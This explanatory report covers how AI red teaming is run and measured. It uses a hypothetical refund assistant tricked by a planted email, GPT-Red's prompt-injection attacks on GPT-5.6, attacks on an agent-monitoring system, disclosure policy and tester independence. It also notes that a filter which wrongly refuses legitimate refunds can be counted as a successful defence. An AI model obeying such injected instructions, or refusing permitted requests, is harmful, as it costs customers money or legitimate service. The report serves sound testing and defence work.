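Suppose the company repairs the refund assistant with a filter trained on the reported email. The table gives invented results for three tests before and after the repair.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The reported email, sent 50 times | 30 unauthorised refunds | 0 unauthorised refunds |
| 40 reworded versions, each sent five times | 104 unauthorised refunds in 200 trials | 22 unauthorised refunds in 200 trials |
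| 500 legitimate requests | 480 handled correctly | 450 handled correctly |

The reported email failed in all 50 trials, which would be almost impossible if its success rate were still 60%, so it clearly works less often than before. But by the rule of three, its true success rate could still be about 6%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 12 emails would have about an even chance of getting at least one refund.

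Attacks can also fail because the test is broken, for example if the test copy has lost its connection to the refund tool. The testers should therefore resend the email to the old version in the same test setup and check that the attack still succeeds about 60% of the time. They should also record the version of every filter. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune Fable 5's classifiers at any time, so a test result may soon be out of date even if the model has not changed.

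The reworded emails use the same trick for the same goal, but vary the phrasing, the language and the position of the instruction. They still succeed in 11% of trials, so the filter recognises the reported email better than the underlying attack. A company that tested only the original email would have closed the report too early. The rewordings also predate the repair, so the testers should run the engine again to search for ways around the filter. Developers need to keep some attacks out of the repair work, since an attack they have trained on is no longer a fair test.

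The retest needs legitimate requests because a filter that blocked every email would pass both attack tests. The 500 requests should include some that look suspicious, such as one from a customer who forwards a fraudulent email and asks whether it is genuine. In this example, the share of legitimate requests handled correctly falls from 96% to 90% after the repair. If the company receives 10,000 legitimate requests a month, the repair will cause about 600 more mistakes each month.

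The company decides to replace the filter with the card rule and repeats all three tests. It can close the report once no version of the attack sends money to a stranger and acceptably few legitimate requests fail. The closing record should list the repair, the versions tested and the results, including the highest attack success rate consistent with those results. The assistant may still try to obey the planted instructions, so the record should describe the flaw as contained, not removed. Staff then tell the reporter, who may want to retry the attack, and add the emails to the tests for every later version of the assistant.

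### When to publish the details

A researcher who reports a software flaw often sets a date for publishing it, so that the software's maker cannot delay the repair indefinitely. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws, and to 45 for others. The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that models can now help write repairs, and that when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

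Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Claude finds in other people's software, not flaws in Claude. It points to a separate policy on Anthropic's own systems for outside researchers who report problems to the company. Infosecurity Magazine draws the same distinction, and reports that Google's Project Zero, which also looks for bugs in other companies' software, will reduce its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

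There appears to be no established disclosure deadline for model flaws. Anthropic's policy on its own systems sets no publication date. It acknowledges researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing and wait for the company's written notice. Its bug bounty has similar terms. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers a form for reporting jailbreaks that consistently extract biological-weapons information from its models, but it also sets no deadline. Anthropic gives other developers a publication date for serious flaws but has not publicly accepted one for its own models.

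A developer may never be able to stop a jailbreak completely, so publishing its exact text on a fixed date could give attackers a working method, which may also work on other companies' models. But without a deadline, a developer can leave users unaware of a risk that they could reduce themselves, for example by withdrawing an agent's permission to issue refunds.

Short deadlines can also expire before a repair exists. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were probably recent, and some repairs may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's policy for software allows a 14-day extension if the people responsible are making progress, and sets a target of seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

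Under a reasonable rule for disclosing model flaws, the reporter could publish the affected versions, the possible harm and any precautions after a fixed period, but would share the exact text of the attack only with developers who need it for repairs and tests. The reporter could publish that text once retests showed that the repair worked.

How long to wait after a repair before publishing a vulnerability's full technical details depends on how people access the model. Anthropic usually waits 30 days after a software patch before it publishes them, because users need time to install the patch. A shorter wait may be enough for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can update it for everyone at once. If people have downloaded the model, old copies may remain in use for years, and the developer cannot repair them.

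## How is red teaming kept separate from training and ordinary evaluation?

Training, ordinary evaluation and red teaming all send inputs to a model and score its outputs, and a developer can run them on the same computers with much of the same software. But they serve different purposes, and mixing them can make a model look far safer than it is, usually because the model has trained on the test's attacks or very similar ones.

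### Three calculations with the same loss

The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ handles input x when the correct output is y. Training changes θ to make the average loss over n training examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ), over θ.

Ordinary evaluation keeps θ fixed and averages the loss over m held-out examples:

(1/m) Σⱼ L(θ, xⱼ, yⱼ).

In ordinary evaluation, developers often replace the loss with a measure that is easier to interpret, such as the share of wrong answers. Evaluation doesn't optimise either measure. The result estimates how the model will perform on further inputs from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions.

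Red teaming also keeps θ fixed, but searches for an input with a high loss:

maximise L(θ, x′, y), over x′ in A.

Here A is the set of inputs that the threat model permits. For the hypothetical refund assistant, A contains every email an outsider could send. A red team usually wants many different bad cases and can miss the worst one, so the highest loss it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum over A.

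| | Training | Ordinary evaluation | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The parameters | Nothing | The input |
| Inputs | Training data | A fixed held-out sample | Anything the threat model permits |
| Result | A new version of the model | An average, with a margin of error | Examples of failure |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the choice of inputs. To estimate average behaviour, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of three GPT-5.6 models, write a new final response to each. About 0.07% of the new responses contained disallowed sexual content. On a benchmark built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, the figure was 5.2%.

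Neither test involved a search for new attacks, so choosing difficult prompts was enough to produce most of this difference. The 5.2% doesn't mean that one user in twenty will see such content, and the 0.07% is weak evidence of what a determined user could obtain.

### A search inside the training loop

Adversarial training puts a red team's search inside the training calculation. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the developer solves

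min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E stands for the average over the data, and S is again the set of permitted changes. The inner part, the maximum over δ, is the search that an engine runs against a classifier. The outer part, the minimum over θ, is ordinary training, except that it uses the altered inputs. In practice the two parts alternate:

1. The software takes a batch of training examples.
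2. It keeps θ fixed and searches for the permitted change that most increases the loss on each example.
3. It keeps those changes fixed and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered examples, with their correct labels.
4. It moves to the next batch and searches again, because changes that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

In the linear fraud classifier, a fraudulent payment with a raw score of s has a loss of ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.44 at the original score of 0.6. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 lowers the score to −0.4, which raises the loss to 0.91. Adversarial training adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss after the attack, rather than the loss on the original payment as in ordinary training.

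If S covers only the features a fraudster controls, adversarial training can reduce the loss by giving those features less weight. But some of them, such as the hour of a purchase, also help identify ordinary fraud, so the classifier may make more mistakes on unaltered payments. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered data. It also takes much more computation. With a seven-step search, each adjustment of θ requires about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

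Developers can use reinforcement learning instead of labelled examples to train a language model against attacks, rewarding responses that resist each attack without having to write the ideal one. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's attacks this way. The min-max formula describes their method only loosely, because in the formula the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, while their defenders usually also had to finish the user's task.

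The formula combines training with red teaming but leaves out ordinary evaluation. After training, a low loss on the altered examples shows only that the model handles its training data under the search used in training. If that search is weak, the model may learn to resist it without becoming much harder to fool in other ways. Vassilev and colleagues describe several published defences against adversarial examples that only hid the gradient, which researchers broke by using an approximate gradient instead. Another group defeated 13 defences with attacks designed for each. A developer therefore has to test the finished model with searches that were not used in training.

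### Four things to keep apart

A test result describes one version of a model, so the model has to stay the same throughout the test. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and the developer updates the model halfway through. If 20 of the first 500 attempts succeed and none of the others do, the overall success rate is 2%, even though the rate was 4% against the old version and 0% against the new one.

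A product's name may not identify its version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the system card, covers a new version of Sol released in ChatGPT on 6 August. The coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version under the same name. The July version had resisted 91% of attacks in a test of web search and function calling (the use of outside software tools). The update includes no result on that test for the August version, so customers cannot assume that the 91% applies to it.

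Test settings also have to stay fixed. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning effort, while Wallace and colleagues tested at roughly the high setting.

Testers need to keep attack data separate from both the training data and the ordinary test data. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 payments in a test set are attacks, and the fraud classifier gets 60% of these wrong but only 1% of the rest. It makes 690 errors, a rate of 6.9%. This figure is useless as an estimate of the error rate for either ordinary payments or attacks, because it depends mostly on how many attacks the testers included. Attacks used in training also have to stay out of the final test. Wallace and colleagues warn that collections of attacks are often small, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

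The attacker system should be separate from the target, partly so that users cannot access the attacker's harmful capabilities. For a fair measurement, the final test also needs an attacker that was not used to train the target. Otherwise, the target has already learned that attacker's usual methods.

The final test also needs a different judge from the one used in training. Suppose the training judge checks only whether the refund assistant called the refund function. An attack that gets the assistant to issue a gift voucher would count as unsuccessful, so the assistant would never learn to resist it. If the final test used the same judge, it would miss the voucher too.

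Developers need the red team's findings to repair the model, but if they see every result of the final test, they can fit the model to that test even without training on its attacks. Suppose they produce 20 repaired versions, each of which truly fails against 5% of attacks, and run them all on the same 200 final-test attacks. If the results are independent, there is a 72% chance that the best-scoring version will appear to fail 2.5% of the time or less. That version is no better than the others, but the developers would release it and report at most half its true failure rate.

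Testers can keep the final test separate from training by controlling what they give developers. They share the full record of any attack set aside for repair work, but only the overall result and a general description of any failures from the final test. If a failure is too dangerous to leave unfixed, the testers give developers the attack and replace it in the final test.

### How attack data leaks

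A developer who removes exact copies of training prompts from the test set can still have a serious leak. Suppose the company behind the refund assistant has collected 1,000 attack prompts, 50 from each of 20 families. A family is a group of attacks that rely on the same trick, such as a forged message from an administrator. The company trains on 800 prompts and tests on the other 200.

If it chooses the 200 at random, about ten will come from each family, and the chance that any family is missing from the test is less than one in a thousand. The model is therefore trained on about 40 examples of every trick and tested on the same tricks in different words.

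Suppose the model learns to resist every attack from the families it was trained on, but 30% of attacks from any other family succeed. The table compares the random split with one that keeps each family together.

| Split | Training prompts | Test prompts | Successful attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 800, from all 20 families | 200, from the same 20 families | 0 of 200 |
| By family | 800, from 16 families | 200, from the other four families | 60 of 200 |

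With the random split, the model's reported failure rate is zero. This correctly predicts how the model will handle more attacks of the same 20 kinds, but not how it will handle a new kind. An attacker who invents a new kind would succeed nearly a third of the time.

Splitting by family gives a rougher estimate than one would expect from 200 prompts, because prompts in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, the correction Kaur uses for related prompts makes the 200 equivalent to about eight independent ones. The company can get a better estimate by repeating the exercise five times, holding out a different set of four families each time. This requires training five models, which is practical for a small filter but very expensive for a large language model.

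The result also depends on how the testers define a family of attacks. An email that uses fake reasoning to obtain a refund could be grouped with other attacks that use fake reasoning, seek refunds, or arrive by email. Holding out one of these groups can leave related attacks in training. For example, if testers hold out refund attacks but keep attacks that use fake reasoning to get customers' addresses, the model will have trained on the technique used in the test, and only the goal will be new.

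Padmakumar and colleagues split their data by goal when they tested their attacker model on goals it had not seen in training. They used 100 prompts on the training goals to choose the best version of the model, another 1,000 to test it, and 29,400 on the unseen goals. Because they chose the version using only training goals, the unseen goals could still serve as an independent test.

The judge was also new, but the same language model generated ideas for disguising requests in both training and testing, so some disguises may have appeared in both. The test therefore provides stronger evidence about new goals than about new methods of attack.

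Tools can also cause overlap between training and testing. A tool that generates test attacks by rewriting stored prompts will reuse old tricks if those prompts came from earlier work to fix the model. A published benchmark can enter a language model's training data when a developer collects text from the web. Testing only on attacks discovered after training ended avoids direct copying, but a recent attack may still use an old trick.

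### Sets for repair, regression and final assessment

A company needs at least three sets of attacks because it uses them at different times and shows them to different people.

| Set | Contents | Who sees the attacks | When testers run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Attacks that developers train on or use to write filters | Developers and testers | During the repair |
| Regression | Attacks that earlier repairs stopped | Developers and testers | On every new version |
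| Final assessment | Families, goals and scenarios missing from the other sets | Testers only | Once, on the version chosen for release |

The email that exposed the refund assistant's flaw would start in the repair set and move to the regression set once a repair stopped it from working. It should never enter the final assessment, because the developers have already used it to fix the assistant.

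OpenAI's test of known prompt injections works like a regression test. OpenAI hid instructions in data from connectors, which link a model to services such as email and calendars. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. A later score below 100% would be an important warning. But the test can no longer show whether one of the two newest models is safer than the other, and it provides little evidence about attacks OpenAI has not collected.

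Even a secret final set becomes dated, because its attacks worked against an earlier model and the new one may fail in other ways. After running the set, testers should start new searches against the frozen version. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, equivalent to one NVIDIA A100 chip running for about 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The company says it will continue automated red teaming while people use the models, and will reproduce reported jailbreaks, mitigate them and retest.

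Measured progress can also depend on the kind of attack. In another OpenAI test, simulated attackers tried to jailbreak the model over several turns, adapting to its responses. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, although it was much better than GPT-5.5 at resisting GPT-Red's prompt injections. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional because it is still changing the test. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-Red is weak at multi-turn jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6 had less practice against strong ones.

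### How GPT-Red trained and tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. Wallace and colleagues first finished training GPT-Red against earlier models. They then had it generate prompt injections, which they included in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning alongside many other tasks. Finally, they tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and against several sets of stored attacks.

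This order favours the defender. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red did not train against GPT-5.6, though it could still query the new model and revise its attempts. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers from later in self-play were generally better at breaking both old and new defenders. A successor to GPT-Red that trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often.

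GPT-Red also had precursors, and OpenAI's two accounts differ on which production model was the first to be trained with their attacks. The announcement says GPT-5.3, while the paper says GPT-5.2. The discrepancy affects any estimate of what the method contributed, because the biggest improvement in the connector test came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Precursors of GPT-Red may have contributed to that improvement if the paper is right, but not if the announcement is. GPT-5.1 predates the method in both accounts.

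### What each reported figure supports

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. According to the chart caption in Wallace and colleagues' announcement, the rate is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in held-out environments, so GPT-5.6 faced a familiar attacker on new tasks. The figure is good evidence that the model's resistance to GPT-Red carries over to new tasks, but it does not show how the model would do against another attacker.

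It is also a rate per attempt. The announcement does not give the number of attempts or the distribution of successes across tasks, so readers cannot work out how many tasks a persistent attacker would break.

The 0.05% applies only to direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added results for indirect injections to its system card on 3 August. These succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, about 75 times the rate for direct injections, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. The indirect-injection rate is the relevant one for an agent such as the refund assistant, which reads emails from strangers.

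OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on the company's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. The announcement names neither the benchmark nor the older model. It also omits the two failure rates, so the drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

The paper describes six direct benchmarks. Five consist mainly of attacks from GPT-Red or related attackers. On one of these five, which covers fake reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The sixth benchmark, TensorTrust, contains attacks that people wrote for an online game about protecting a password. If the hardest benchmark is one of the five, the sixfold fall mainly shows progress against a familiar kind of attacker. Precursors of GPT-Red had probably helped to train the older model too, since according to both accounts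 their use began within the previous six months. The comparison would then be between two generations of the same method, not between models trained with and without it.

Wallace and colleagues kept some indirect injections out of training so they could test GPT-5.6 on them. They ranked one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which an agent edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

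Splitting by strength tests whether training on weak attacks helps against strong ones. It does not separate attack families, so a weak fake-reasoning attack could be in training and a strong one in the test. The coding test is a stricter check because the whole setting was new to GPT-5.6, though GPT-Red still wrote the attacks. Wallace and colleagues also monitored the held-out results during training. They do not report whether they used those results to choose between versions; if they did, the held-out sets were no longer a fully independent final test.

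Two further tests used scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition. GPT-Red wrote new attacks for these scenarios and succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. When OpenAI reran the human contestants' attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The judge reported one success, but people found this to be a mistake. The human attacks are the best evidence that the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red, because the contestants wrote them for other models. But the attacks date from late 2025, and the contestants had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

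| Reported result for GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | What was new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of direct attempts succeed | GPT-Red, searching afresh | The environments |
| Six times fewer failures on the hardest direct benchmark | Not stated, but probably GPT-Red or a related attacker | Not stated |
| More than 50%, and up to 89%, of indirect attacks resisted | GPT-Red | Stronger attacks, other datasets or the coding domain |
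| Fewer than 4% of indirect attempts succeed | GPT-Red, searching afresh | The competition's scenarios |
| All human attacks resisted | Contestants in 2025 | The attacks and the people behind them |

Depending on the test, attacks on the same model succeed almost never or nearly half the time. These results are consistent because OpenAI selected some attacks for their strength and averaged the results of others over every attempt. Some judging errors also prevent any model from scoring 100% on certain tests. A buyer who sees only the 0.05% figure would still get a very incomplete picture.

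### Training with the attacker and keeping a fair test

A red-teaming engine can still be useful in training. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a model with fixed parameters, the same kind of model with access to the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests. This is better evidence for using attackers in training than the comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, because those models differ in many ways besides their training against attacks. A company that kept its best attacker out of training to keep its tests independent would probably release a less robust model.

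Ordinary evaluation remains necessary because making a model more resistant to attacks can make it worse in other ways, which a red team would miss if it counted only successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it did not become safer simply by refusing more. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to resist attempts to override its higher-priority instructions. Its science and mathematics test scores stayed about the same, but its win rate in chats against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

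A separate final test can keep the benefits of integration if the company plans it before training begins:

1. Testers set aside some attack families and scenarios, along with a judge that the developers will not use.
2. Developers train against the engine as much as they like and use the repair and regression sets freely.
3. They choose a release version and freeze it, together with its filters and settings.
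4. Testers run the withheld attacks once. They then search for new attacks, using people or an engine that had no part in training.
5. Testers report the result. After the release decision, they give the successful attacks to the developers for the next version.

If the result is bad enough to require more training, the company needs a new final test for the new version. It can reuse the old attacks to check whether the repair worked, but can no longer use them to estimate how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

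Withholding attacks from training may leave the released model less safe than it could have been. OpenAI accepted this risk when it kept the stronger half of one set of attacks out of GPT-5.6's training. The risk is small if a company withholds a few hundred attacks out of many thousands, but larger if it withholds a whole family that criminals already use. Attacks known to be in use should therefore go into the repair set, and the final test should rely on rarer families and new searches for attacks.

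The company can keep a small part of the final set secret for several model generations, to compare models on attacks none of them has trained on. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing both models on this secret part would show how much of that improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

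## Who should carry out the tests?

A developer's own staff know the model best, but they share the company's interest in releasing it. Outsiders are freer to report bad results but usually have less access to the system. Developers of large models therefore use several kinds of tester.

### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Expertise | Incentives | Cost to the developer | Freedom to publish |
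|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Up to full white-box access, before release | The model and its history | Shares the company's interest in a release | Salaries and computing | The company decides |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Often one specialist field | Wants to be hired again | Fees | Depends on the contract |
| Government institute | By agreement, sometimes before release | Often national security subjects | Public safety and other government aims | Mainly staff time | The government decides |
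| Public competition | Usually black-box, in prepared scenarios | Many people with different methods | Prizes and reputation | Prizes, organisers and computing | The organisers decide |
| Unsolicited researcher | The same as any customer | Varies widely | Curiosity, reputation, bounties or personal experience of harm | Sorting the reports | Free unless terms of service or bounty rules restrict it |

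Outsiders can find weaknesses that a company's own tests have missed. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* described a three-week attack on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Two testers, one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities. Outside evaluators also bring specialist knowledge, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), but their results, like anyone's, may not hold outside the settings they tested.

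Government institutes have tested models before release since at least 2024. That year OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release (FedScoop, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). US AISI and UK AISI (2024) then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the institutes published their technical report on 19 November.

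Competitions can be cheap for the amount of testing they produce. In the public competition on attacks against agents, the prizes came to about $4.60 for each successful attack, not counting the organisers' work or computing costs.

### The case for outside researchers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025) calls a developer's own staff first-party evaluators, outsiders with a contract second-party, and those without one third-party. In a summary for Stanford CRFM, lead authors Shayne Longpre and Ruth Appel argue that many third-party researchers find flaws but do not report them, because they lack legal protection and a clear place to send a report. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that probably affects several. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that many flaws appear only once millions of people use a model, when a small internal team is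 badly placed to notice them.

The first of the paper's three proposals is a standard flaw report, which the FLARE-AI form later put into practice. For flaws in a model's output, the report should give the share of relevant prompts that produce the bad output.

The second proposal is for every provider to run a disclosure programme that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report flaws anonymously and still talk to the company while it fixes them. The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would also set a date for telling the public and handle requests for more time.

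The third is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and an engine that sends thousands of attacks might breach either rule. Under the proposal, the company would publish rules for researchers and take no legal action unless it had evidence that someone had broken them. It would also stop banning the accounts of researchers who kept to the rules. This matters because a ban ends the test immediately, without a court case.

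A company's safe harbour binds only that company. If a researcher tested the hypothetical refund assistant on a real customer's account, the customer could still complain to the police, and the company's promise would not prevent a prosecution. A safe harbour works best when researchers use their own accounts or a test copy.

Longpre and Appel make a plausible case that flaws go unreported, but they don't estimate how many. The success of similar protections in computer security is their best evidence that the proposals would help.

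### Testing the developers' objections

Developers worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. A conditional safe harbour addresses much of this worry, since someone who steals customers' money breaks its conditions and loses its protection. But while an attack is under way, a researcher and a criminal can look identical in the developer's logs. Registering researchers in advance would help the developer tell them apart, but it would also let the developer choose who may test its product.

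A researcher could also publish an attack before anyone has fixed the flaw it exploits. Longpre and Appel propose delaying publication, which works well for flaws that companies can fix but less well for jailbreaks.

Confidentiality is a weaker reason for refusing unsolicited researchers, who normally see only what customers see, but it is a serious concern when outsiders work inside the company. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes using codenames for unreleased models, even in conversations where everyone knows the real name, and making a restricted copy of its code for each evaluation. These precautions reduce accidental leaks but do not settle what an evaluator may publish on purpose. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that this causes disputes because information that a company regards as a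 trade secret may also be needed to judge a model's risks.

The best-supported objection is the volume of reports, since Google has had trouble with duplicates and invalid submissions. A standard form makes reports easier to sort, but software that generates bad reports can also fill in the form. A coordination centre could remove each duplicate once, so that a dozen companies don't each have to do it. Without money and expert staff, though, the centre would only move the backlog from the companies to itself.

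### Five questions about independence

A tester can be independent in some respects but not in others, depending on who pays, who chooses the targets, who sees the results first, who can redact them and who checks the fixes.

Payment matters because a contractor who depends on one customer has a reason to please it. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Unpaid evaluators can have conflicts too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies,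 and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

The choice of targets can determine the result before testing begins. If a company hires an honest contractor to test its refund assistant but limits the test to the chat window, the contractor won't find an email that causes the assistant to pay a stranger.

Developers have good reason to see results early, since they need time to repair a dangerous flaw. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists this among its principles for outside assessors. The delay before publication should have an agreed limit, as with flaws in software.

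Control over redactions can matter more than payment. Under a reasonable rule, the company may remove secrets but not unfavourable conclusions, and the evaluator may say publicly that a removal has weakened the evidence. Even then, a company can leave information out of the documents it gives to reviewers or the public. When METR assessed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

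Checking that a repair worked is easy to forget. If the tester leaves after the first report, the developer alone decides whether the flaw is gone. Including a paid retest in the original contract can prevent this.

### When models test models

An independent tester may not be enough if the tester and the developer use the same AI. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software that one model writes, another defends and a third attacks. Under the engineering standard IEEE 1012, the tester should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still overlook the same flaws because their models have the same training data.

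Ghanem treats independence as a measurable property of a pair. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder creates a flaw in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the tester misses it. If the two act independently within each situation, the chance that a flaw escapes both is

E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E is the average over situations. Cov, the covariance, is positive when the builder and the tester tend to fail in the same situations.

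Suppose half the situations are easy and half are hard. The builder creates a flaw in 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, which averages 10%. The tester misses 10% of flaws in easy situations and 50% in hard ones, which averages 30%. An undetected flaw remains in 4.6% of situations, more than the 3% you get by multiplying the averages, because most flaws occur in the hard situations, where the tester misses more of them.

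To measure this, testers can plant flaws that the builder did not create and compare the two miss rates:

ρ = (miss rate on the builder's own flaws) / (miss rate on planted flaws).

In the example, the tester misses 46% of the builder's flaws and 30% of flaws planted evenly across all situations, so ρ is about 1.5. A value of 1 indicates independence, and a value below 1 means the tester is especially good at finding this builder's mistakes.

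People share blind spots as well. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. He also cites recent measurements in which language models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. Nobody has yet measured shared blind spots across building, defending and attacking together, and Ghanem calls that part of his argument a hypothesis.

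His remedies include using different kinds of model, and using exact programs for the flaws they can detect. An exact program can, for example, compare the refund assistant's accounts before and after an attack. A human reviewer adds less if they read the model's verdict before forming their own.

GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 share an origin, which could give them the same blind spots but could also help the attacker, since attacks often transfer best between similar models. Using a judge from the same family is a clearer concern because it may accept mistakes it would make itself.

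### Who defines a failure

All these tests require someone to decide what counts as a failure. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, examines that decision using 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. According to the report, organisers usually gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, ask them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results.

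The public normally joins red teaming after the company has built the system. Participants can show that it fails but have little say over whether it should exist, what it should do or which harms matter most. Singh and colleagues call this an imbalance of power, and ask whether public red-teaming events protect the public or use it as a resource. They also found that the events help people learn how generative AI works and where it goes wrong, which has value even if nobody discovers a new flaw.

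The company that runs the refund assistant might define failure as sending money to a stranger. A customer whose bank has replaced a stolen card might care more about the assistant refusing a legitimate refund. A red team using only the company's definition would count that refusal as a successful defence.

Singh and colleagues want evaluations to start from people's everyday experience of harm, and to happen early enough to influence the design. They would also examine the organisation that builds a model, a concern they share with Majumdar and colleagues. Their interviews and observations are good evidence of how practitioners think and how these events work, but not of whether earlier public involvement produces safer models. Testing that would require comparing systems built with and without it.

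### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

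The EU AI Act does not require providers to hire outsiders for adversarial testing. Annex XI, which lists the technical documents they must keep, refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing". Companies can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise independent external evaluations in addition to their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

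Article 55 covers few of the systems that red teams test. It does not apply to a fraud classifier, which is not a general-purpose model. A shop that builds a refund assistant on someone else's model normally has no duty under the article either, although the model's provider may have one. The article also provides no safe harbour for researchers who test without permission.

US federal law has no equivalent duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share red-teaming results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, Trump unveiled the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of six technology companies signed it and pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

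California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

The most extensive access for outsiders depends on companies' promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same pledge.

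Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise by 15 October, when it announced employee-like access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

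OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows the main arrangements at the two companies.

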